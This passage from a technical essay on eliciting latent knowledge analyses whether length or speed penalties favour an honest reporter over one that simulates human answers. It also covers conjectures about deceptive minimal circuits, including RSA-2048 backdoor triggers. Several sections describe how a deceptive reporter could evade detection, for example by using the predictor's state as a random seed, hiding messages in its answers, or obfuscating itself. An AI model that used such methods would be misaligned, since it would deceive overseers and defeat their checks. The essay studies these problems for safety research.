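The simulator needs little more than a pointer to one place in the predictor's model, the answer that goes into the training set. The translator needs rules for expressing the model's contents in ordinary language. Christiano illustrates the difference with a predictor's model of a trillion bits, to which the simulator adds 1,000 bits and the translator adds 10,000. A *simplicity prior*, which halves a program's probability for each extra bit, favours the simulator by a factor of 2^9,000, even though 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the total. The real gap could easily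 be larger, since 10,000 bits would hold only 500 pointers into a model with a million variables.

Christiano describes the same problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A system that already has machinery for predicting people can reuse it to get a good score, but may have to build new machinery to put its own information into words.

However, sharing can also shorten the translator. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), by Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, compares two models that deduce consequences from axioms about the world. The translator turns the question into a logical statement and looks up whether it holds. The simulator looks for a deduced statement of the form "the person answers a to question q" and outputs a, treating the question as a string of characters without interpreting it.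 If both were written from scratch, the translator would be longer because it has to encode what language means. But a predictor that models speakers already contains much of that information, and Hubinger thinks it very plausible that reusing it would remove the simulator's advantage.

He gives two cases where it would not. If the predictor models people neuron by neuron, it may forecast their speech perfectly without containing a dictionary that anything else could easily use. If it does contain a usable account of how people turn facts into words, that account may include their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse the account would be to copy it whole, and the resulting "honest" reporter would repeat those mistakes.

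### Making the translation pay for itself

Christiano's proposed remedy uses the overlap between knowing a language and knowing how people speak it. An honest model describes the language twice, once in its translator and once in its model of people. Describing the translator first could shorten the description of the people.

The proposal gives one network two output *heads*, one honest and one that predicts human answers, and sets its parameters in two stages. The first stage sets both heads and about half the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest at random and starts again whenever the heads disagree on a set of carefully labelled questions. If only one in 2^10,000 random fillings gives a world model in which people use language correctly, requiring agreement shortens the description by 10,000 bits, because the description only has to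 distinguish between the fillings that pass.

| Model | World model | Heads | Saved by requiring agreement | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest translator alone | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both heads, agreement not required | N | 11,000 | 0 | N + 11,000 |
| Both heads, agreement required | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The saving depends on the assumption that random people are no more likely to speak correctly than a random translator is to translate correctly. If plausible worlds tend to produce competent speakers, fewer fillings fail the test and the saving is smaller. Even at best, the two answerers tie in length. Christiano thinks the method can recover only the bits spent on the honest head, because a network could always satisfy the test by making one head a copy of the other.

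Christiano also points out that a simplicity prior could have found this compressed model without any special training method. The shortest description of the honest answerer may therefore already be about as short as the simulator's. But that version of the honest answerer would have to solve a hard search problem every time it answered a question, so Christiano moves the search into training. His 9,000-bit gap therefore applies to programs that have to answer reasonably quickly.

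To break the tie, Christiano proposes two ways of labelling. In one, a person answers questions in the ordinary way. The other is a more elaborate process, with many cameras, witnesses and AI assistants, that catches some of that person's mistakes. The agreement test uses only questions that both processes get right. The training data also include questions that the ordinary process gets wrong, so a head that imitates the ordinary labeller no longer fits the data. A head that imitates the elaborate process still fits, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000, since a model can't easily simulate assistants as large as itself. Pairing the honest head with the simple imitator takes N + 1,000 bits, and a pair of elaborate imitators takes N + 2,000.

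The remaining problem case pairs an elaborate imitator with a simple one. This pair loses on description length only if requiring the two imitators to agree saves less than 1,000 bits. That is plausible if the two labelling processes nearly always give the same answer anyway. Christiano calls the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

### How a simulator could use the same discount

In his reply, Hubinger looks for ways a bad model could benefit from the agreement test. The network's own heads determine what the test checks, so a model can impose almost any condition on the second stage, and its description grows only by the bits needed to state that condition. A simulator could use the heads to check whether the world model predicts one part of each training input from another. Hardly any random filling passes this check, so it saves a great many bits. The honest model could add the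 same condition to its own. But a world model that predicts the training data that well probably already contains people who speak correctly, in which case the honest condition rejects almost nothing further and saves too few bits to offset the translator's 10,000.

Hubinger tries to prevent this by testing agreement on every possible input instead of on the training data. People would answer many of those inputs wrongly, so the test has to exempt any question that the person in the model wouldn't understand. But if the second stage fills in people who understand nothing, every question is exempt and the heads pass without agreeing about anything. Requiring agreement then saves no bits, and the honest head again has the longer description. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it close to fatal for this version.

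A subtler attack changes the simulated people so that some complicated event never occurs. His example is a human living for a million years, which never appears in the training data and would take many bits to describe. He is more hopeful about replacing the exemption with a fixed class of basic factual questions, if developers can define that class without referring to a model of a person.

### A simulator that borrows nothing

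By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had stopped treating parameter sharing as the central case, though it seemed almost inevitable to them if developers trained the predictor and reporter together. If a method keeps the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter can still build its own model of the questioner, which may still be shorter than an honest translation. A method that prevents this has to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably also work against a simulator that reuses the predictor's model. The self-contained simulator is therefore the harder case, and also the more general one, since it can arise even when the predictor's subject has nothing to do with people.

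Christiano had already argued, in a note on mismatches, that the two-stage method could fail here. In his comparison, the good model has to specify c, and the bad one has to specify the questioner's model of the world. The bad model's description is shortened by the fact that the questioner's model and the predictor's describe the same reality. People may learn about the world by looking for simple models that fit their experience. If so, a simplicity prior suits the bad model well, whereas there is no apparent reason to think a randomly chosen correspondence would produce human-like models as often. Christiano calls this argument shaky and allows that c might turn out to be simple.

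Christiano and colleagues suggest another way to offset the length that translation adds to an honest reporter. The reporter's translation rules work only if the predictor's variables mean what the rules assume, so the rules contain information about the predictor. A simulator works with any predictor that produces a suitable video. They therefore propose adding to a reporter's length the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, which is roughly the number of bits still needed to specify the actual predictor.

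Suppose the translation takes 345,000 bits and the predictor only 100,000. In the ideal case, the translation fits no other predictor, so its total stays at 345,000. The simulator's total includes the whole predictor and comes to 406,000 bits. Storing a copy of the predictor in the simulator, so that it gives nonsense answers when attached to any other, would not reduce this total, because the copy also takes 100,000 bits. The honest reporter now loses only if the translation is longer than the simulator and the predictor combined, for instance because the predictor consists of a few simple laws and the translation is very long.

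A predictor of a world with people in it can't be quite that simple, because it has to contain information about psychology, even if only as probabilities for the initial state of the atoms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to favor the honest reporter. A simulator also specifies how people answer questions, so it shortens the description of that part of the predictor by the same amount. The honest reporter therefore has to make up for any extra length of its own by shortening the description of the other parts. They don't consider the matter settled.

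## Which answerer is faster to run

If developers penalize running time instead of length, the honest reporter seems to have a clear advantage, because it can look up what the predictor has already computed about the diamond. The questioner simulator starts again from the actions and the video. Christiano and colleagues point out that this requires inference across the questioner's whole model, even for a simple question.

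The questioner's model from the length comparison has 1,000 yes/no variables that each depend on five others. Trying every combination of values would take 2^1,000 steps, so we assume the simulator approximates. If it guesses a value for each variable and then revises every variable a hundred times, at ten steps per revision, it takes about a million steps. The honest reporter needs about three steps, two to read the variables that locate the diamond and one to compare them.

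The proposal is to add the reporter's running time to its training loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × running time

The number λ sets the weight of the time penalty. The penalty applies to each question separately, so training favours a low average time. In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's architecture and the input instead of measuring it, because training requires a differentiable quantity. If the labels are perfect, training selects the faster reporter.

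### When the predictor is enormous

Three steps are enough only if two variables determine where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with ten trillion nodes and suggest that answering almost any question might require looking at a large number of them. If the honest reporter reads one node in a thousand, it takes at least ten billion steps, which makes it at least 10,000 times slower than the simulator. The simulator still takes a million steps because its work depends on the size of the questioner's model, not on the size of the predictor.

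This counterexample works only if inference in the questioner's model stays easy on the training questions, and developers can try to make it hard. One person could operate the vault and try to fool colleagues who watch the video, then use knowledge of the plan to label what happened that night. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. A colleague who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that nobody tampered with the camera, so a simulation of that colleague gets the label wrong. To match the operator's labels, the simulator has to check all 100 weaknesses. If the tricks combine three weaknesses at a time, there are 161,700 combinations. At a million steps each, the simulator needs about 160 billion steps, while the honest reporter needs ten billion and is again faster.

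Christiano and colleagues think this advantage might last as predictors grow. A larger predictor solves harder inference problems to forecast the video. The honest reporter can reuse those solutions, while a simulator that matches the predictor's inferences as well as it can has to solve the same problems from scratch.

Asking what an encrypted message in the video says favours neither reporter, because neither can answer. The simulator would take far too long to infer the answer from the encrypted text. The predictor can't decrypt the message either, so it has no result for the honest reporter to look up.

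A training question is therefore useful only if it is hard to work out from the video in the questioner's terms, the predictor has solved it anyway, and somebody knows the right answer. Questions about the operator's tricks meet these conditions when the predictor has to identify the trick to forecast the video.

Even then, honest translation has to be the fastest shortcut. A simulator could read from the predictor which three weaknesses the operator used, then check only that combination in the questioner's model. This takes little more than a million steps and still matches the operator's labels. But if a plan relies on a property of transistors that the questioner has never heard of, the information from the predictor corresponds to nothing in the questioner's model, and the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

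Christiano and colleagues have no general method for writing such questions and would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them case by case. Still, they find this counterexample more hopeful than the one about length, because they can't rule out a dataset on which the honest reporter is the faster answerer.

### Charging for the predictor's work

So far the penalty has covered only the reporter's own steps. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing it for the computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond, and leaves. Hours later, the screen rips. If the predictor works through events in order, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. A simulator needs the forecast video through to the end, because the rip will change what the questioner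 believes.

However, the questioner's belief is sometimes settled before the facts are. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so well that no clue can ever appear, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, the questioner is certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the questioner will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, training can select it, and the resulting reporter will give the wrong answer about this robber.

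### Both costs in the Game of Life

To check that these arguments still hold when made more precise, Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

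The predictor models the world as it really is, cell by cell. It starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys the rules, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Its observations give only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

The questioner sees the same totals but doesn't think in cells. The questioner's world consists of objects, which have typical sizes and habits:

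| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions decay into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions decay into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active regions decay into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions emit it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns | Active regions emit it on 0.1% of steps |
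| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions turn into it on 10% of steps |

The last two categories cover whatever the questioner can't identify. Each object corresponds to a pattern of cells. D, for example, is the five-cell pattern called a glider in the Game of Life.

Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. The honest reporter answers as follows:

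1. Look up the cell pattern for the object.
2. In each history that the predictor still considers possible, go to the time in question and check whether the pattern is at that place.
3. Add up the probabilities of the histories in which it is.

The questioner simulator uses the predictor's histories only to find out what the questioner would see:

1. For each history that the predictor still considers possible, compute the totals that it would produce.
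2. Go through the object histories that the questioner considers possible, discard those that would produce different totals, and rescale the rest.
3. Add up the probabilities of the remaining object histories that have the object at that place and time.
4. Average the results over the predictor's histories, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a block's total stays at five, and two cell histories fit the observations. One contains a glider and has probability 0.2. The other contains a boat, a five-cell pattern that never moves, and has probability 0.8. The questioner's only class for a boat is "Stable", which it considers unlikely, and it gives a D a probability of 0.9. When asked about a D, the honest reporter answers 0.2. The simulator gets the same totals from both histories, so it answers 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.9.

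Suppose the familiar objects were much larger patterns. The honest reporter has to store each pattern, so the reporter's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to store how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the length of this description grows more slowly. For example, changing "moves two cells per step" to "moves 2,000 cells per step" adds only about ten bits.

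The honest reporter's running time also grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it compares the whole pattern with the grid. Most of the simulator's time goes into checking which object histories fit the totals. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who lived among larger objects would observe the world in larger blocks, so this work too would grow more slowly than the number of cells. They don't give a formula. If we suppose that matching takes n steps per history for a pattern of n cells, and the questioner's inference takes 1,000 × √n, the honest reporter is faster up to a million cells and slower beyond that:

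| Cells in the pattern | Honest reporter (steps) | Questioner simulator (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | 10 million |

An honest reporter may be able to run faster by checking only some of the pattern's cells, though. Suppose that anything else that might plausibly be in the same place differs from the pattern in at least half of its cells. Then checking 20 randomly chosen cells would mistake something else for the pattern at most about once in a million times, however large the pattern is. Storing the positions and values of 20 cells takes a few hundred bits, so this reporter might be shorter as well as faster than the simulator. The counterexample needs objects that have no such shortcut. People made of atoms seem more likely to meet that condition, since no fixed arrangement of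 atoms is common to all of them.

### How many bits a slow program costs

A penalty can count both length and time, but then developers have to decide how much time is worth one bit. Leonid Levin's measure Kt gives one answer. For a string x,

Kt(x) = min over programs p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program.

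The logarithm makes sense for someone who has to search for the program. There are about 2^|p| programs of length |p|, so trying each for t steps takes about 2^|p| × t steps, and the logarithm of that is |p| + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the search time, and so does doubling its running time.

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) builds a probability distribution on the same idea. The distribution comes from a search in which phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before it and gets half the weight, so the total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

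Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's distribution is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

where the sum runs over all programs that produce x. They propose a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

On a log scale, the penalty for a program p with running time t is 2|p| + log₂ t under Schmidhuber's prior and |p| + log₂ t under the variant. Despite its name, the original speed prior gives length twice as much weight as Kt does. Length counts once because longer programs are less likely to be generated at random, and again because they get a smaller share of each phase.

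Under both priors, a simulator that runs a million times slower than the honest reporter pays only about 20 extra bits. If the penalty is proportional to time, it pays a million times as much. In the earlier example where the predictor already models people, the simulator adds 1,000 bits to the predictor and the honest reporter adds 10,000. Suppose the honest reporter takes 1,000 steps and the simulator takes a billion:

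| Reporter | Length (bits) | Steps | Cost under Kt | Cost under Schmidhuber's prior | Cost if only time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 20,010 | 1,000 |
| Simulator | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,030 | 2,030 | 1 billion |

The honest reporter would win under Kt only if the simulator were about 2^9,000 times slower, which would make it too slow for any computer to run. If developers instead add a fixed penalty for each step to the length, the honest reporter wins with any penalty above about nine millionths of a bit per step.

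Kt also penalizes a slow honest reporter very little, because it counts only the logarithm of running time. If the translation takes 45,000 bits and a self-contained simulator takes 306,000, the honest reporter wins under Kt even if it has to read trillions of nodes. Under either prior, the result depends almost entirely on length. The penalty that Christiano and colleagues propose is proportional to time, so it can favor the faster of the two even if that one is much longer.

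Filan and colleagues prove that prediction with S_Kt works well when the data come from a process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. Let L be the expected loss, over n predictions, of a forecaster who knows the process. The expected loss of the S_Kt predictor is larger by at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

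where D grows no faster than log n. If the data contain no randomness, the number of mistakes also grows no faster than log n. Filan and colleagues prove this second result for Schmidhuber's prior too, but leave random data as an open question. Their method fails there because each random bit lengthens the program by about one bit, and counting those bits twice adds a cost that can grow in proportion to n.

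These guarantees are about predicting the data, here the labels, so they don't favour either of two reporters that both match every label. For sequences that some program can compute, Filan and colleagues also show that much slower programs eventually contribute nothing to S_Kt, where "much slower" means that the ratio of the running times grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. A simulator that takes a million times as long on every question has a constant ratio, so it has a 20-bit penalty but still contributes.

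Developers couldn't apply either prior exactly in any case. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated in at most exponential time and S_Kt in at most doubly exponential time, but that neither can be approximated in polynomial time. If S_Kt were quick to compute, a program could quickly generate a sequence in which each bit is the one to which S_Kt assigns the lower probability. A predictor based on S_Kt would then get every bit wrong, which contradicts the theorem that it makes few mistakes on sequences that can be generated quickly.

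Even without the logarithm, "fastest" can mean several things. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists the average number of steps, the maximum number of steps, the number of gates in a circuit, and the circuit's depth. A limit on the maximum leaves time to simulate the questioner on any question the honest reporter could answer in fewer steps than the limit, while a limit on the average doesn't leave this spare time. Neither measure gives a probability distribution without a term for program length, because infinitely many programs can be equally fast. Counting gates avoids this, since only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates.

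The same review notes that the argument for honesty depends on penalizing depth. Depth could indeed reverse the result for the enormous predictor. To find out whether the diamond is at any of ten trillion points, a circuit can combine the points in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish after 44 layers. The simulator that revises its guesses a hundred times needs at least a hundred layers, because each round starts from the results of the last. The honest circuit is far larger but shallower, so it wins if developers penalize depth and loses if they penalize size. (A simulator might also find a shallower method of inference.)

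### Using the predictor's state as a random seed

The questioner simulator ignores most of the predictor's state, and developers might try to use this to detect it. Several entrants in a 2022 contest suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state, or whose answers are hard to predict.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a way around this that takes little compute. The reporter can treat the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a simulated dice roll. It works out which worlds the questioner would consider possible given the video, then uses the seed to pick one of them, with the probabilities that the questioner would assign. In the Game of Life example, about nine in ten predictor states would lead this reporter to answer that the block contains a D. Its answers change with the state, but the changes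 are unrelated to whether the cells form a glider.

Picking a world this way adds little to the time simulation takes. If simulating the questioner is much faster than translating, it remains much faster with the seed, so a time penalty still favours it.

A stronger proposal rewards answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Answers based on a scrambled seed would be of little use to an AI with limited computing power. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that the questioner can't check. Developers could respond by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to agree with one another. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter could still encode a message in its answers about some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. When tampering is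 possible, even whether it occurred is such a fact. The organization treats the existence of a fast way to encode such messages as a substantial extra assumption, and it awarded prizes to proposals that would fail only under that assumption.

Other entrants tried to make honesty save time directly. The predictor would translate its current picture of the world into human terms, hand it to a separate helper AI that reasons as a person would, and use the result in its own forecast. If the translation is honest, the helper does useful work that the predictor would otherwise have to do. A simulator gains nothing, because it has to do the person's reasoning before it can describe the world. But the predictor could save even more time by describing a fictitious world in which everything depends on the output of a computer running a calculation that the predictor needs. The helper would then spend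 its time on that calculation.

### Checking answers against each other

A simulator is fast partly because it can treat every question separately. Christiano and colleagues consider removing this advantage by comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. If two nights involve nearly the same actions, but the reporter mentions tampering only on the night when a person could have seen it, the developers have reason to be suspicious.

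In a more detailed example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across all plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond merely looks safe. Some plans have a feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, so the diamond ends up looking safe about half the time. The questioner notices X but sees no significance in it, and so expects the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time.

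Over many nights with X, the honest reporter's answers include tampering on 49% of nights, a successful defence on 1%, and both on about 0.5%, which is as often as two unrelated events would coincide. The simulator bases its answers on the videos. The diamond looks safe on half of the nights, and the questioner considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations, so the simulator reports each on about 25% of nights but hardly ever both. Unrelated events this common would coincide on about 6% of nights. Developers can penalize this pattern without knowing what X does. They only need to see that safe-looking videos are much more common with X than the questioner expected.

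To avoid the penalty, a simulator has to take other situations into account before it answers a question about this one, and it has no information about which ones the developers will use for comparison. Complexity theory gives some reason to think this could be very hard. When two witnesses can't communicate, as when police interview suspects in separate rooms, each has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the other was asked. If the questions are chosen cleverly, the witnesses can't, in general, work out such answers even in exponential time. If the checks put a simulator in a similar position, answering honestly might be the fastest way to pass them.

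But Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find some way to look consistent. If it couldn't, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. For the check on correlations, they sketch a reporter that starts with the questioner's beliefs and looks for events that will seem suspiciously related. It then changes its answers to hide the relationship while keeping them compatible with the video. Almost all of this work depends only on the size of the questioner's model.

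However, the reporter has to know in which direction the questioner's expectations are wrong, and finding out seems to require running the full predictor on several inputs. A model of intermediate size might be enough. If the questioner's model has N nodes, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N, then running the intermediate model a million times evaluates 2 × 10^6 × N nodes, which is still 500,000 times fewer than the predictor contains.

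In the online discussion of the report, a reader doubted that a model only twice the size of the questioner's would capture most of the differences between the questioner and a predictor a trillion times larger. If a plan relied on a trick that the intermediate model didn't capture, the reporter couldn't identify what to hide, and the check would catch it. A co-author replied that the most suspicious correlations probably arise where the predictor and the questioner disagree most, and that even a small improvement on the questioner's model would reveal many of those disagreements. A rough approximation of the difference would also be enough to hide most of the correlation. The cheating reporter might be slightly less consistent but could make up for it in speed. Making consistency count for more than speed is also risky, because people are wrong about some correlations, and a reporter that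 shares their errors may look more consistent than an honest one.

Neither side had a proof. Christiano and colleagues called their own argument far from watertight, and the author said in the discussion that it would be less clear how to extend the counterexample to a check on which the honest reporter always did best.

Christiano and colleagues also hope, more modestly, that the fastest reporter would at least contain an honest translation, even if it sometimes used shortcuts instead. Developers could then try to learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, in a form that people can use, and keep only the translation. They find it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties on time and inconsistency would usually produce such a reporter.

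## The conjecture that minimal circuits are not deceptive

So far we have compared particular ways of answering, and the result depended on the sizes of the questioner's model and the predictor. Christiano's 2018 conjecture concerns the smallest circuit, whatever it contains. *Open question* asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, which we will call a *deceptive* circuit. Such a circuit performs well in training, but its outputs on other inputs systematically serve some other goal. One of Christiano's examples, the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to a given accuracy, is close to question answering.

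The discussion under the note made "solves a problem" precise. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and let R(x, y) be a score between −1 and 1 for the output y on the input x. A circuit C solves the problem if

E[R(x, C(x))] ≥ 0

where the average is over inputs drawn from D. To require 99% agreement with a set of labels, for example, we can let R be 0.01 for a match and −0.99 for a mismatch. The definition ignores inputs that D never produces, which is where deception would do its damage. It also allows scores that reward harmful outputs, so the conjecture needs some further assumption about D and R. The participants agreed that this assumption would be very hard to state.

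### Cutting out the extra reasoning

The argument for the conjecture starts with a circuit that has a goal of its own and predicts well only because it works out that good predictions serve that goal. Another circuit could skip this reasoning and have the conclusion "predict well" built in. It would have fewer gates, and it could never reach the opposite conclusion.

The later discussion gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that nobody could factor, and then acts catastrophically. Developers can't test for this because they can't produce the input that triggers it. But the circuit has to check whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, which takes around ten million gates by long multiplication. Those gates don't affect any training score, so a smaller circuit without them solves the problem equally well.

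In another version of the argument, Christiano says that if the daemon solves the problem, the computation that solves it is somewhere inside the daemon, and we could use that computation alone. Nobody has to know how to extract it, because the smallest circuit is at least as small as any circuit that extraction could produce.

Both versions assume that the part of the circuit that solves the problem would still work without the part that pursues the other goal. The natural way to prove this would be to describe a procedure that turns any deceptive circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. *Open question* explains that no efficient procedure can do that, because someone could have *obfuscated* the circuit, that is, scrambled it cryptographically so that it computes the same outputs but inspecting its gates doesn't help anyone work out how it computes them.

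One reader objected that obfuscation starts with a plain circuit and makes it larger, so an obfuscated circuit is never the smallest. The reply was that this is a reason to believe the conjecture but not a proof of it. Obfuscated circuits are only examples of how tangled a computation can be, not a well-defined class that a proof could exclude. Being small might itself make a minimal circuit tangled, if the same gates serve several purposes, and then there may be no simpler original to recover.

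Obfuscation also makes it harder to detect a questioner simulator. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals to train a second model that reads the reporter's activations and predicts what the questioner will do. If the activations improve the predictions a lot, the reporter probably contains a model of the questioner. A deliberately obfuscated simulator would evade this test, but obfuscation takes extra gates, so a penalty on size would work against it.

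### Predicting a person who has time to spare

The conjecture fails if the task requires simulating an agent with other aims. One commenter imagined a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. An accurate circuit must contain something like the opponent, but this seems an unfair counterexample, because the task requires it. The commenter therefore supposed that the opponent knows the later games will be different. During training, the opponent imitates another player, whose strategy encourages us to reply in a way that leaves us open to a strong counter-attack. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains this imitated player. We use the circuit to win those games, then lose the later ones.

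Another comment describes a task closer to question answering. The circuit has to predict what a person would say about an input after thinking for n steps, where n can be any number up to k. Suppose k is 100, simulating one step takes a million gates, and each answer is 1,000 bits long. The obvious circuit chains 100 copies of the one-step simulator and adds a selector of about 200,000 gates that picks the output of copy n. A circuit without the selector is slightly smaller, but it always outputs what the person says after 100 steps, whatever n is.

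The smaller circuit is still accurate if the person never uses the extra steps to change an answer on an input that could come from training. The person can use the extra steps for other purposes on any input they recognize as coming from elsewhere. The selector would have prevented this by stopping at step n.

Another participant replied that if extra steps never change the answer in training, a single copy of the one-step simulator is also accurate, and it is 100 times smaller. This defeats the example as first stated. But the commenter also gave a more general version, in which only some inputs require the full simulation:

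| Circuit | Gates | Accurate if one step always suffices | Accurate if some training inputs need 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 million | Yes | No |
| 100 copies, last output | 100 million | Yes | Yes, if the person leaves finished answers alone |
| 100 copies with a selector | 100.2 million | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, the circuit needs all 100 copies for hard inputs, and leaving out the selector gives the simulated person spare time on easy ones. Removing the part of the person that recognizes training inputs may not make the circuit smaller. If the person is a neural network, the same neurons may contribute to every answer, and on training inputs their other effects would look like noise.

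This counterexample applies to question answering only if the circuit has to simulate the questioner. It may not have to if the labels are perfect, but if labellers have many unrelated bad habits and the standard is strict, the smallest circuit may do some simulation. The extra steps are dangerous only if the simulated person intends to use them for some plan. An ordinary questioner who thinks for longer about a perfect photograph still believes the diamond is there.

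### Merging many tasks into one

Hubinger's reply to Christiano, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), gives a more general argument. It concludes that if the fastest way to solve some set of natural tasks is to learn a method for each one, and this learning produces a deceptive method for one of them, then there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

Hubinger represents each task T as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each action. A *policy* π chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is the total reward it can expect. C(π, x) is true if π behaves deceptively in state x, and π counts as deceptive if this is true in at least one state. The argument then runs as follows:

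1. Take a set of N tasks such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average value over the set is at least B. Assume that it works by using the examples to search for a good policy and then running whatever it finds.
2. Assume that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Merge the tasks into a single task T\*. Its states are the states of all N tasks, kept separate. Each episode begins by choosing one of the tasks at random and then follows that task's rules, without ever crossing into another.
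4. Each task is equally likely, so the value of a policy on the merged task is its average value on the originals:

 V_T\*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_T(π)

A circuit reaches B on T\* exactly when it averages B on the original set, so π_learn, the smallest circuit that averages B on the original set, is also the smallest that reaches B on T\*. The states of T_bad are also states of T\*, so the minimal circuit for T\* is deceptive.

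The argument works because selecting for a small circuit limits the total amount of computation but doesn't make the inner search look for small circuits. The fastest search may find a slow policy, including one that spends time on deception. Hubinger adds that if real-world data mostly follow simple rules, a fast learner has to favour simple policies. He argues separately that simplicity favours deception, because powerful optimizers with simple goals have short descriptions and most simple goals are not the ones developers intend.

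Hubinger thinks that many realistic environments are varied enough to have the same effect as the merged task, though the task itself may look contrived. He cites work by Ortega and colleagues, who argue that an agent with limited capacity can learn to learn even when all its data come from a single source. He concludes that in such cases a penalty on computation can't guarantee safety by itself, though it might still be part of a solution.

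### Why not store the answers?

The main objection in the discussion concerned step 1. We use machine learning because we don't know how to write an image classifier directly. If someone knew the finished classifier, running it would be faster than learning it again each time. The objector pointed out that if minimizing a circuit removes unnecessary scheming, as Christiano argues, it should also remove the search and leave only the result. A circuit for many tasks could identify the current task and then apply the best stored policy for it.

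Hubinger had anticipated part of this in a footnote. With few tasks the smallest circuit probably resembles a lookup table, but the table grows with each new task while the learner stays the same size. Suppose the learner takes ten billion gates and each stored classifier takes two million. For 1,000 tasks the classifiers take two billion gates, which is smaller than the learner. For 10,000 tasks they take 20 billion, so the learner is smaller, as it is for any number of tasks above 5,000. If the stored classifiers shared most of their parts, so that each task added only 200,000 gates, that threshold would rise to about 50,000 tasks.

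Part of the disagreement was about whether to measure circuit size or running time. Hubinger pointed out that a stored table is fast on a computer that reads only one entry, but takes a huge number of gates as a circuit. The objector eventually accepted that minimal circuits and fastest programs differ. In a later discussion of the argument, another participant agreed that a table always beats learning if a program can read only the part it needs, although the program still has to spend time reading the input.

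Hubinger also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex, or bowl-shaped, function. Nobody could store the answer for every such function, and he would be surprised if the fastest method weren't something like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The objector agreed that a plain table would fail but still expected good shortcuts to beat a general search. In the objector's view, learning is for people who don't know enough about a problem to write the shortcuts down.

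The objection has some force for very long searches. The number of gates in a table for n-bit inputs grows roughly as 2^n. A search that takes exponentially many steps also needs exponentially many gates when written as a circuit, so it may be little or no smaller than the table. Hubinger's assumption is most plausible for searches that take few steps compared with the number of possible inputs, as gradient descent usually does.

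Another participant noted that a circuit without any search could still be a problem, because it might compute the same deceptive policy that a search would have found. But Christiano's original argument then applies again, since a circuit that stores a policy could leave out any part that doesn't improve its score.

### From deception to simulation

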